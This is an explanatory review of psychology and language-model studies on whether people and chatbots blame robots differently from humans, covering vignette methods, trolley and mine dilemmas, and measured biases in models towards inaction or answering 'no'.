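# Do Language Models Reproduce Human Double Standards Between Robot and Human Actors?

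## What would it mean for a language model to copy a double standard?

People sometimes apply a double standard to machines and humans, judging the same act differently depending only on which of them performed it. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, found that people blamed robots more than humans for declining to sacrifice one person to save many. Other psychologists have found that people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same crash. In everyday speech "double standard" implies unfairness, but this definition does not, since someone may have good reasons to expect more of a driverless car than of a tired commuter.

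Since 2023, researchers have put such stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. A model might pick up human attitudes towards robots from the text, but it might then lose them in post-training. Whether models share these attitudes matters to roboticists, who increasingly let language models plan what a robot does next, and to psychologists who would like to survey models in place of people.

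Any answer also depends on when the models were tested. Most of the direct tests used models from 2023, and models change quickly. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested models' trust in algorithms in mid-2024 and again, on newer models, in January 2026. Part of their result reversed between the two rounds.

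### One story, two actors

A vignette is a short written scenario that someone reads and then judges. The method dates from the 1970s, according to *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making*, a vignette study of mothers' choices. It is appealing because the experimenter can vary one feature of a scenario and hold the others fixed, so a difference in the answers should come from that feature.

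*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical pair of scenarios. In one, a driver for a supermarket chain swerves on a cold and windy day to avoid a vehicle that has suddenly changed lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. The driver and the vehicle are the actors, meaning whoever performs the act. The study has a between-subjects design, in which each participant reads only one version and the researchers compare the two groups' average answers. Participants therefore can't adjust their answers to look even-handed.

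Changing only the actor is harder than it looks. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, the questions about the human crash concerned only the driver, while those about the machine crash concerned the automated driving system and its manufacturer together. Readers of the machine version could therefore blame a company as well as a car.

### How a model takes part

A model can answer the same question as many times as the experimenter likes, and researchers have used that freedom differently.

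Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, gave each model one item per prompt. One prompt described a robot nurse who brings an ill boy a big present, and asked for a desirability score from -5 to 5 with no explanation. The human versions of such behaviours went into separate prompts. This imitates the between-subjects design, because nothing in the robot prompt reveals that a human version exists. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero, so that each prompt produced the model's single most likely answer.

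Chu and colleagues instead sampled each model repeatedly. They opened a new chat session for every run and treated each session as one participant, with 117 sessions per model for each version of the supermarket crash. Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, which a single answer cannot show. But the 117 sessions are draws from one system, and their answers cluster much more tightly than the answers of 117 people.

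Bo and colleagues asked the model, in a single prompt, to rate its trust in both a human expert and an algorithm, and repeated this 100 times for each task. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) identifies carryover, the influence of an earlier condition on a later answer, as the main obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from this kind of within-subjects design. Bo and colleagues randomised the order of the two actors, which evens out any advantage of coming first. But each prompt still presents the actors side by side, so the result is not directly comparable to a study in which each person saw one actor.

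Separate prompts have their own weakness. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that changing one detail in a prompt can also change what the model infers about unstated details. If "fully automated vehicle" replaces "driver", the implied car may also become newer and slower. A difference in ratings would then mix any double standard with the effect of imagining a different crash. The experimenter could specify the car's speed and age, but according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), this makes those details artificially prominent and distorts the answer in another way. Human readers presumably fill in missing details too, so the objection weakens claims about why a model's ratings differ more than it weakens the finding that they differ.

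### What the question asks

Researchers ask about the same act in several ways, and the answers need not move together.

- **Permissibility** concerns the rule: may the actor do this?
- **Wrongness** concerns the act.
- **Blame** concerns the actor, and takes in what the actor intended and could have prevented.
- **Responsibility** can mean several things. Chu and colleagues asked in one study how far the driver caused the death, and in another whether the driver was responsible for the action.
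- **Intention** concerns whether the actor meant to do it.
- **Desirability** concerns how welcome the behaviour is.

Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that such judgments differ in how much weight they give to the actor's mind and to the outcome. That difference matters a great deal for machines, because many readers doubt that a robot has intentions. Such a reader could rate a robot's act as less intentional than a human's but just as wrong. Judgments of permissibility and blame can differ even for human actors. Malle and colleagues' participants generally thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person for many, yet they blamed humans more for doing so than for doing nothing. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, also separates moral blame from financial responsibility. It cites a survey in which people held both developers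 and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

A double standard is therefore specific to the question asked. A model could copy people's double standard about blame but not the one they have about intention.

### The actor gap and its four outcomes

The actor gap, G, puts a number on a double standard:

G = average rating when the actor is a machine − average rating when the actor is a human

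If people give a robot 60 points of blame out of 100 and a human 50 for the same act, G is 10. Some researchers subtract the robot's score from the human's instead. For example, a positive gap in Bo and colleagues' work means more trust in the human, so readers have to flip its sign before comparing it with G.

The model's G divided by people's G on the same question measures how faithfully the model copied the double standard. The table uses a hypothetical gap of 10 for people.

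| Outcome | Model's G ÷ people's G | Model's gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | near 1 | 10 |
| Ignored | near 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | above 1 | 20 |
| Reversed | below 0 | −10 |

A ratio of 0.5 is a weak copy, but there is no agreed cut-off between a weak copy and no copy. The ratio is also misleading when people show hardly any gap to copy. Chu and colleagues asked how much negative feeling the supermarket crash evoked, and people answered 7.38 for the automated vehicle and 7.43 for the driver, a difference well within chance. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave 8.50 and 8.11 in November 2023. The ratio is about −8, which the table would label "reversed", even though people showed no double standard to reverse.

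People also don't have one fixed gap between how they judge humans and how they judge machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares two findings on automated driving. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both erred, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation they tested. To tell whether a model copies a human double standard, we therefore need to compare its gap with the human gap for the same story.

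Many papers report Cohen's d instead of the raw gap, or alongside it. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. A one-point gap is large if nearly everyone answers within half a point of the average, but small if answers are scattered across the whole scale. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.5 a medium effect.

Using d to compare people with models can be very misleading. On a ten-point scale, people in the supermarket experiment rated the automated vehicle's blame at 6.73 and the driver's at 5.24, a gap of 1.49. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave 6.38 and 5.35 in the same month, a gap of 1.03, or about 70% of the human one. But d divides the gap by the spread of the answers, which was about 2.5 points for people and only about 0.8 for the model. As a result, d was 0.59 for people and 1.31 for GPT-3.5, more than twice as large.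 The raw gap is the better guide here because a model's small spread reflects how little one system varies from run to run, not how differently it treats the two actors.

### Matching levels and missing the gap

A model can agree closely with people about both human and robot actors and still miss the double standard entirely. The invented numbers below show average blame, from 0 to 100, for five mishaps.

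| Mishap | People: human | People: robot | People's gap | Model: human | Model: robot | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets to water the office plants | 10 | 14 | +4 | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Drops a customer's parcel | 25 | 37 | +12 | 30 | 31 | +1 |
| Sends a traveller to the wrong platform | 30 | 40 | +10 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Hands a patient the wrong pill | 60 | 68 | +8 | 64 | 63 | −1 |
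| Drives on after hitting a cyclist | 90 | 96 | +6 | 91 | 89 | −2 |
| **Average** | **43** | **51** | **+8** | **47** | **47** | **0** |

The model is never more than seven points away from people on any story, for either actor. Its average for both actors is 47, halfway between people's 43 and 51. Each average is off by only four points on a 100-point scale, but the errors run in opposite directions and together erase the eight-point gap. The ratio is therefore 0, meaning the model does not reproduce the double standard.

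Correlations hide the failure even better. The Spearman correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items. To compute it, rank the items in each set, take the difference D between the two ranks of each item, and, if no ratings tie, apply

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of D²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items. In the table people and the model put the five mishaps in the same order, for humans and for robots, so the correlation is a perfect 1 for each actor. Now rank the gaps. People's gap is smallest for the plants and largest for the parcel, while the model's is largest for the plants and smallest for the cyclist. The squared rank differences add up to 20, and the correlation is 1 − 120 ÷ 120, or 0.

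A high correlation between a model's moral ratings and people's doesn't show whether the model shares their double standards, because ratings differ by as much as 80 points between mishaps and by only eight between actors. The correlation mostly reflects general agreement that abandoning a cyclist is worse than neglecting a plant. Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, a figure that critics discuss in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Wachowiak and colleagues found that GPT-4 tracked people's ratings well for each actor but mostly failed to track the differences between actors.

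The ratio and the correlation of gaps also measure different things. A model whose gaps were all a tenth the size of people's would have a ratio of 0.1 but a perfect correlation, because its gaps would be largest in the same stories as people's.

Studies that ask only about robots cannot measure a gap between judgments of robots and of humans. Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, asked 82 people and six language models from 2023 whether a robot should lie to a child or an older adult in four scenarios. In the harmless scenarios, where the robot might deliberately lose a game, people were more willing than most of the models to let it deceive. No scenario had a human carer, so the study cannot show whether the stricter models hold robots to a special standard of honesty or disapprove of anyone who deliberately loses a game.

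### Why dilemmas need four stories

In a sacrificial dilemma, where one person can be sacrificed to save several others, the actor may act or do nothing, and each choice attracts its own blame. Two actors and two choices make four vignettes, and the quantity of interest is a difference between differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = (robot blame for inaction − robot blame for action) − (human blame for inaction − human blame for action)

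Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people give a human 40 points of blame for doing nothing and 60 for acting, and give a robot 55 for doing nothing and 50 for acting. Blame for doing nothing minus blame for acting is −20 for the human, which is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. The same difference for the robot is +5, so the interaction is 5 − (−20), or 25. A positive interaction is the inaction asymmetry, in which blame for doing nothing, compared with blame for acting, is higher for robots than for humans.

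Subtracting the actor gap for acting (−10) from the actor gap for doing nothing (15) also gives 25. Averaging the two gaps would give 2.5, which might lead a researcher to conclude that people treat robots and humans almost alike. The interaction can be positive even if people blame the robot less for doing nothing than for acting. If the robot had received 45 for doing nothing and 50 for acting, the interaction would still be positive, at 15.

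The same four outcomes apply as before, and the ratio is now the model's interaction divided by people's. A model that gave robots and humans alike 20 more points of blame for acting than for doing nothing would copy people's omission bias exactly, but its interaction would be zero.

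## Do people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing?

In one family of stories, people usually blame robots slightly more than humans for doing nothing. The first of these stories, from Malle and colleagues' 2015 study, is set in a coal mine. The actor, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the switches on the mine's railway and spots four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the actor switches it onto a side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill one miner working there in a headset that protects him from the noise of a power tool.

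The story pauses there, and participants say whether it is morally permissible for the actor to switch the train. Some then read that the actor switched the train and others that it did not, and all of them mark on a slider how much blame the actor deserves. The design is between-subjects, so each participant sees only one actor and one choice. Malle's group has often also asked whether the choice was morally wrong.

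The 2015 study shows little difference in how permissible people found the robot's and the human's actions. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the answers of 127 participants and found that 73.5% allowed the robot to switch the train and 65.4% allowed the human to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which summarises the study together with a follow-up, reports clearer differences in wrongness and blame. Far fewer people called the sacrifice wrong when the robot made it. People blamed the human considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but they blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for switching it.

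### Did the order reverse, or did the difference shrink?

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 follow-up, Malle and Scheutz go further and describe the 2015 blame result as a full reversal, in which people blamed the human more for acting and the robot more for doing nothing. Either pattern counts as an inaction asymmetry, but anyone testing a model needs to know which to expect. A model that blamed a robot equally for acting and doing nothing would fit Zhang and colleagues' description and contradict Malle and Scheutz's.

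Both patterns appear in the 2016 experiments. Malle and Scheutz wanted to know what sort of robot people imagine when they read "repair robot". They added comic-style drawings to the mine story and showed each participant one of four actors: a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot, or an artificial intelligence that watches the railway through cameras. The text about the two robots was identical. For the first experiment, they recruited 633 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

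These participants gave the human 47.9 points of blame for switching the train and 27.8 for leaving it alone. They gave the mechanical robot 24.0 for switching and 31.4 for leaving it alone. So the order did reverse, with the human blamed more for switching and the robot more for leaving the train alone. The interaction was 27.5 points. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the actor made no difference, was .014, below the conventional threshold of .05.

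People treated the humanoid robot and the AI much as they treated the human, and blamed both more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for many, but only if the robot looks mechanical. The evidence that the robot's appearance matters is weak. The direct comparison between the mechanical and humanoid robots gave a p-value of .11, so the difference in the drawings may have had no effect.

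A second experiment, with 941 new participants, did not reproduce the asymmetry. People blamed every actor more for switching the train than for doing nothing, by 13.4 points for the mechanical robot and 18.1 for the human. Malle and Scheutz pointed out that even a real effect will sometimes not appear in a sample, and they ran a third experiment with 423 people. In this one, the actor could save the four miners by opening a chute and dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks.

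Participants who read the chute story without a drawing gave the robot 26.4 points of blame whichever choice it made, and gave the human 53.0 for opening the chute and 22.3 for leaving it shut. Zhang and colleagues also describe equal blame for a robot's two choices. Participants who saw a drawing of the mechanical robot blamed it slightly more for doing nothing (38.7) than for acting (33.6). The reversal therefore appeared only when people saw the mechanical robot, and then only by 5 to 7 points. Malle and Scheutz tested the interaction, but not whether the robot's own difference of 5 to 7 points differs from zero.

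The third experiment provides weaker evidence than it appears to. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of .031 for the story without drawings, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test of the same statistic gives about .06. With drawings, the p-value for the mechanical robot was .08. Together, the three experiments make it likely that blame for the robot depends less on its choice than blame for the human does, but not that people generally blame robots more for doing nothing than for acting.

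### How much the wording matters

Malle and Scheutz also varied one phrase in the first experiment. Half of the participants read that the actor had to decide whether to switch the train onto the side rail, and the other half read that it had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". The asymmetry disappeared among people who read the second wording.

The mine story has been in print since 2015 and may be in a language model's training data, so a careful experimenter would rewrite it before testing the model. But a rewrite that draws attention to the victim could remove the asymmetry in people too. If the model then showed no asymmetry, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had failed to reproduce the human one.

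Judgments of wrongness are even less stable. In the first experiment, when participants saw a single drawing, 14% said the mechanical robot had acted wrongly and 27% said the human had. When they saw five drawings, one for each paragraph, the figures were 27% for the robot and 20% for the human. Nobody had predicted this reversal, and it may well be due to chance. The inaction asymmetry did not reach significance for wrongness in any of the three experiments. In the third, 24% called the mechanical robot's inaction wrong and 18% called its action wrong, while the figures for the human were 20% for inaction and 25% for action. This pattern is in the expected direction but well within what chance could produce. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people are reluctant to call either choice wrong because the dilemma offers good reasons for both.

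Zhang and colleagues cite work by Komatsu in which neither the actor nor the choice affected judgments of wrongness. This agrees with what Malle's own group found after 2015 and does not count against the asymmetry in blame.

### Japan and the United States

An earlier study by Komatsu, using a translated version of the mine story, did not find the American blame pattern among Japanese participants. Komatsu and colleagues thought differences in method made the Japanese and American results hard to compare, so they repeated the experiment with a more careful translation. One translator put the story into Japanese, another translated it back without seeing the original, and the researchers reconciled the two English texts.

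The analysis included 503 Japanese participants recruited through an online crowdsourcing service. They blamed the robot and the human nearly equally for switching the train, giving them 36.3 and 38.3 points. For leaving the train alone, they gave the robot 30.4 points and the human 22.0. Both actors received more blame for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but the difference was 16.3 points for the human and only 5.9 for the robot. The interaction between actor and choice was 10.4 points (d = 0.18, p = .06).

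Komatsu and colleagues then ran the chute story in both countries at once, with 712 Japanese and 422 American participants in the final analysis. Again people blamed the robot and the human about equally for acting (42.4 and 41.2), but blamed the robot more for doing nothing (23.7 against 14.3). The difference in blame between robot and human was 8.2 points larger for inaction than for action (d = 0.15). This interaction did not differ detectably between the countries, though the higher blame for the robot's inaction was not significant among the Americans alone.

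The effect was much larger among participants who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the actor had left it shut. They blamed the robot just under 17 points more than the human (d = 0.53), and the effect was about the same size in Japan and the United States. The actor had failed to do something they approved of, so they had more to blame it for. A model's average answer could miss a difference like this. If a model rates the sacrifice as impermissible, the low blame it assigns to a robot that does nothing may reflect that rating much more than how it judges robots.

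In the chute experiment, 50.6% of Japanese participants said it was permissible for the robot to act, and 39.7% said so for the human. Americans judged the two about the same, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. A double standard about permissibility seems to vary by country even where the double standard about blame does not.

The Japanese data also bear on whether a robot's looks affect blame. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants in the chute experiment six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did, but the robot participants imagined was unrelated to how much blame they gave. If a mechanical appearance drove the asymmetry, we would expect some relation, although choosing a picture afterwards is a cruder measure than seeing one while reading.

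### People who refuse to blame a robot

Many participants reject the idea that a robot can be judged morally. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, 35.5% said in their written explanations that a machine was not a proper target of blame, because it lacked moral capacities or because its programmers were responsible. In Komatsu and colleagues' first Japanese experiment, 16.3% of those who read about the robot refused to judge it morally.

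How researchers handle answers from people who object to blaming a robot affects where the double standard appears. Malle and Scheutz kept these answers in their main analysis and found that the asymmetry remained without them. They noted that these people often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's average blame for both choices. Komatsu and colleagues removed such participants before analysing blame.

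Removing the zeros may help to explain a difference between the papers. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, the mechanical robot received 23.9 points less blame than the human for acting and only 3.6 points more for doing nothing. In Komatsu and colleagues' experiments, the robot and the human received about the same blame for acting, and the robot received 8 to 9 points more for doing nothing. The interaction is positive in both papers, but in 2016 it came mostly from the robot receiving less blame for acting, and in 2021 from it receiving more blame for doing nothing. Removing the zeros would raise the robot's blame for both choices, which would shift the 2016 pattern towards the 2021 one. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

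A model can also answer that robots cannot deserve blame. Scoring that answer as zero produces a different gap in blame between robots and humans than excluding it does, and only excluding it matches Komatsu and colleagues' human figures.

### When the machine is a program

Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot with "an artificial intelligence program" and the repairman with a railway worker. In their first experiment, 195 undergraduates read the standard trolley dilemma, in which the actor can switch a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The students blamed the program more than the worker (44.0 points to 31.6), whether it switched the trolley or did nothing. They blamed each actor about equally for the two choices.

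In a second experiment, 194 other undergraduates read the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The scenario did not explain how a program could push anyone. Students blamed both the program and the worker more for pushing than for doing nothing, and which of the two was the actor made no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the thought of pushing someone provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people disregard who does the pushing, though they call this speculation.

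Zhang and colleagues then gave both dilemmas to 236 more students and interpreted the results as broadly consistent with the first two experiments. However, the average blame ratings in the trolley dilemma look rather different. Students blamed the worker more for acting (47.7) than for doing nothing (34.0), but blamed the program equally for both (44.4). This nearly matches the pattern in Malle and Scheutz's chute story without drawings. The difference may be chance, since the interaction between actor and choice across the two dilemmas was not significant. Reading one dilemma may also have affected answers to the other.

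The table sets out the average blame in each experiment that reports all four figures. The last column gives the interaction, calculated before rounding.

| Experiment | Machine | Human acts | Human does nothing | Machine acts | Machine does nothing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, switch, neutral wording | Mechanical robot, drawn | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
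| Malle and Scheutz, chute | Robot, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 30.7 |
| Malle and Scheutz, chute | Mechanical robot, drawn | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 | 22.8 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, switch, Japan | Robot, text only | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 10.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, chute, both countries | Robot, text only | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 | 8.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trolley | AI program | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 | −5.2 |
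| Zhang and colleagues, footbridge | AI program | 52.3 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.9 | −4.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trolley, read with footbridge | AI program | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 13.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, footbridge, read with trolley | AI program | 62.0 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 38.9 | 2.9 |

In all seven rows that do not involve a footbridge, people blamed the machine more than the human for doing nothing, by 4 to 10 points. On the footbridge they blamed the machine about 2 points less. The difference in blame for acting varies much more, from 27 points less for the machine to 15 points more, and most of the disagreement about the interaction comes from this variation.

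Malle and Scheutz's results suggest one possible reason for the negative interaction in Zhang and colleagues' first trolley experiment. Malle and Scheutz also found no asymmetry for an AI, as distinct from a mechanical robot, and suspected that most people have no clear picture of an "AI" and so judge it as they would anyone. That would explain the missing asymmetry, but not the extra 12 points of blame that Zhang and colleagues' students gave the program.

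### Missile strikes and sea rescues

The pattern reverses outside trolley dilemmas. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI could either launch the missile and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two percent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to all three actors but blamed them differently. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but held the machines about equally responsible for either.

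Cancelling is the closest thing in this story to doing nothing, since no missile is launched. Relative to blame for launching, blame for cancelling was higher for the human than for the machines, so the interaction is negative. Malle and colleagues think people see the pilot as part of a social structure in a way that a machine is not. A model that had learned a general rule to blame robots more than humans for inaction would get this case wrong.

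In the missile strike and the mine story without drawings, blame for a human depended on the choice, while blame for a machine hardly did. This does not hold in a different kind of dilemma, where doing nothing is not an option. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall and colleagues ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total, comparing judgments of robot and human rescuers who could save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent person than when it saved the two culpable ones, and the pattern recurred in a web survey of about 19,000 people.

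Laakasuo and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, describe a version set at sea, where two drunk people have caused the emergency. In this version, people condemned a rescue robot that saved the drunk pair but accepted either decision from a human lifeguard.

The rescue results also undermine a common summary of the mine experiments, that people expect robots to save as many lives as possible. In the sea rescue, people let the human save the greater number but condemned the robot for doing the same. The mine story could not have shown this, because all of its miners are innocent and saving more lives always means acting, while saving fewer means standing by. Someone who blames a robot for leaving the train alone might therefore object to its passivity or to the number of deaths. The rescue dilemma removes passivity as a factor, and people still don't give the robot credit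 for saving more lives.

Laakasuo and colleagues use the rescue dilemma and medical cases to argue that people don't simply dislike machines making moral decisions. People accept a human nurse forcing medication on a patient but object when a machine does so in identical circumstances. Yet they allow both human and machine nurses to disobey an order that would violate a patient's autonomy. If people disliked machine decisions in general, they should object to the machine in both cases.

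### Studies that find no double standard

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found little difference in how people blame humans and autonomous machines when the two interact. In two studies, people blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed it, and the size of that difference did not depend on whether the actor was human or machine. In a third, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans once they see the machines as autonomous.

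That conclusion is compatible with people judging robots and humans differently for doing nothing in a dilemma. Breaking a norm is usually a clear failure, but in the mine dilemma every option breaks one. When the norm is clear, people may not need to consider whether the actor is a robot or a human.

Other studies differ even on which actor people blame more. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study with evidence from the United States, Japan and Germany, reviews the literature and describes the findings as mixed and strongly dependent on context. Shank and DeSanti used real incidents in which an AI had broken moral norms and found that people judged the AI less harshly than a human who did the same. In studies by several other researchers, including Stuart and Kneer, participants blamed artificial agents about as much as humans, or more. People's reactions to car crashes,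 discussed later, are similarly divided.

### How large and how stable is the effect?

The best single estimate comes from Malle's own group. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle, 2021), as cited by Komatsu and colleagues, reported an average interaction of d = 0.25 over a series of studies with more than 3,000 American participants, which is half of a conventional medium effect. In Komatsu and colleagues' data, the d for an interaction is roughly the interaction divided by twice the spread of individual answers. That spread is about 30 points, so a d of 0.25 corresponds to about 15 points of blame.

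Effects of that size are easy to miss. A standard calculation suggests that an experiment needs about 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction with a d of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues' first experiment had 195, which gives it a chance of about 40%. Its null result on the interaction is therefore only weak evidence against the effect, though its large overall gap between actors is still a real difference from the American findings. Low statistical power also helps to explain why Malle and Scheutz found the asymmetry in one experiment but not in the next.

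The figure may also change over time. Malle and Scheutz expected people's responses to robots to change as industry and the media changed the reality of robots in society. Their experiments, and those of Komatsu and colleagues, predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People who now talk to an AI every day may judge one differently, and a model trained on recent text may reflect newer attitudes than the mine experiments recorded.

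Whether a model appears to match human judgments can thus depend on which human study it is compared with. Suppose a model's blame ratings for robots and humans in the chute story showed an interaction of 10 points. That would be slightly larger than the 8.2 points Komatsu and colleagues found, but only a third of the 30.7 points Malle and Scheutz found for the same dilemma without drawings.

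## Do language models copy the blame for inaction?

No published study appears to have given a language model all four versions of a sacrificial dilemma, in which a robot or a human either acts or does nothing. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) reports testing GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on dilemmas that varied whether harm came from an action or an omission, but not who the actor was. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models dilemmas about a car in traffic, but the car was always driverless. The closest evidence comes from work on omission bias, which is easy to overinterpret.

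### A strong preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models and participants answered the same 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices. The other nine set a person's interest against the group's, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

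In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Rule-following alone would not explain this, because a model that merely followed rules such as "do not kill" would favour inaction only where action broke one. In the nine group problems, however, the models were more altruistic than people and more often endorsed taking action, by donating money or helping a competitor.

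A second experiment, with 474 new participants, also found that the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be phrased as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering "no" means staying under the first phrasing and leaving under the second. Wording influenced people's answers somewhat, but people had no such bias towards "no". The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception among the models.

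Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask strangers to judge their conduct. They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the raw text predictor and Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Chat training therefore seems to have produced the preference for inaction, at least in Llama.

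The models in these experiments advised a person or played the part of one. People apply a double standard to advisers as well. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), average blame for a human adviser was 3.30 for recommending action and 3.39 for recommending inaction, compared with 4.16 and 5.26 for a robot adviser. The increase in blame from recommending action to recommending inaction was therefore about 1.0 larger for the robot, although the statistical evidence for this interaction was inconclusive. The evidence that people blamed the robot more than the human for recommending inaction was very strong. A chatbot with an amplified omission bias would often recommend inaction, the advice for which people blamed the robot most.

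### Inaction, or the word "no"?

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias from 218 pairs of stories. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model says whether the driver should tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver intervenes, and the model says whether the driver should stop the friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who thinks it should live would answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias.

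The eight models varied widely. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered "no" twice in 55% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 45%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 6%. But Gemini answered "yes" twice in 23% of pairs, so it leaned towards intervening. Wu and Deng, in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 was more inclined to act than Qwen-1.5-14B and Llama3-8B. The average rate also depends on the stories. It was about 30% on the ones Lee and colleagues selected because simulated philosophers disagreed about them, but 17% on a random sample of the full pool.

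In both versions of the deer story, "no" is the answer that leaves things as they are, so a model that favours inaction and a model that favours the word "no" would get the same score on this measure.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several ways the form of a question influences the answers of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million prompts. Huang asked about each decision as something to approve and as something to oppose, swapped the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Results are on a scale where 0 means the form of the question has no effect and 1 means it has the largest possible effect.

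Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off had the largest bias, 0.91 towards "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, Huang detected no preference for rejecting the proposition in the question. Reversing the yes-or-no question barely changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning (0.08, within chance), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the option that endorsed the proposition. The bias towards "no" in the 2024 models that Cheung and colleagues tested therefore does not reliably predict the biases of newer models, some of which lean towards agreeing.

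### When models condemn inaction

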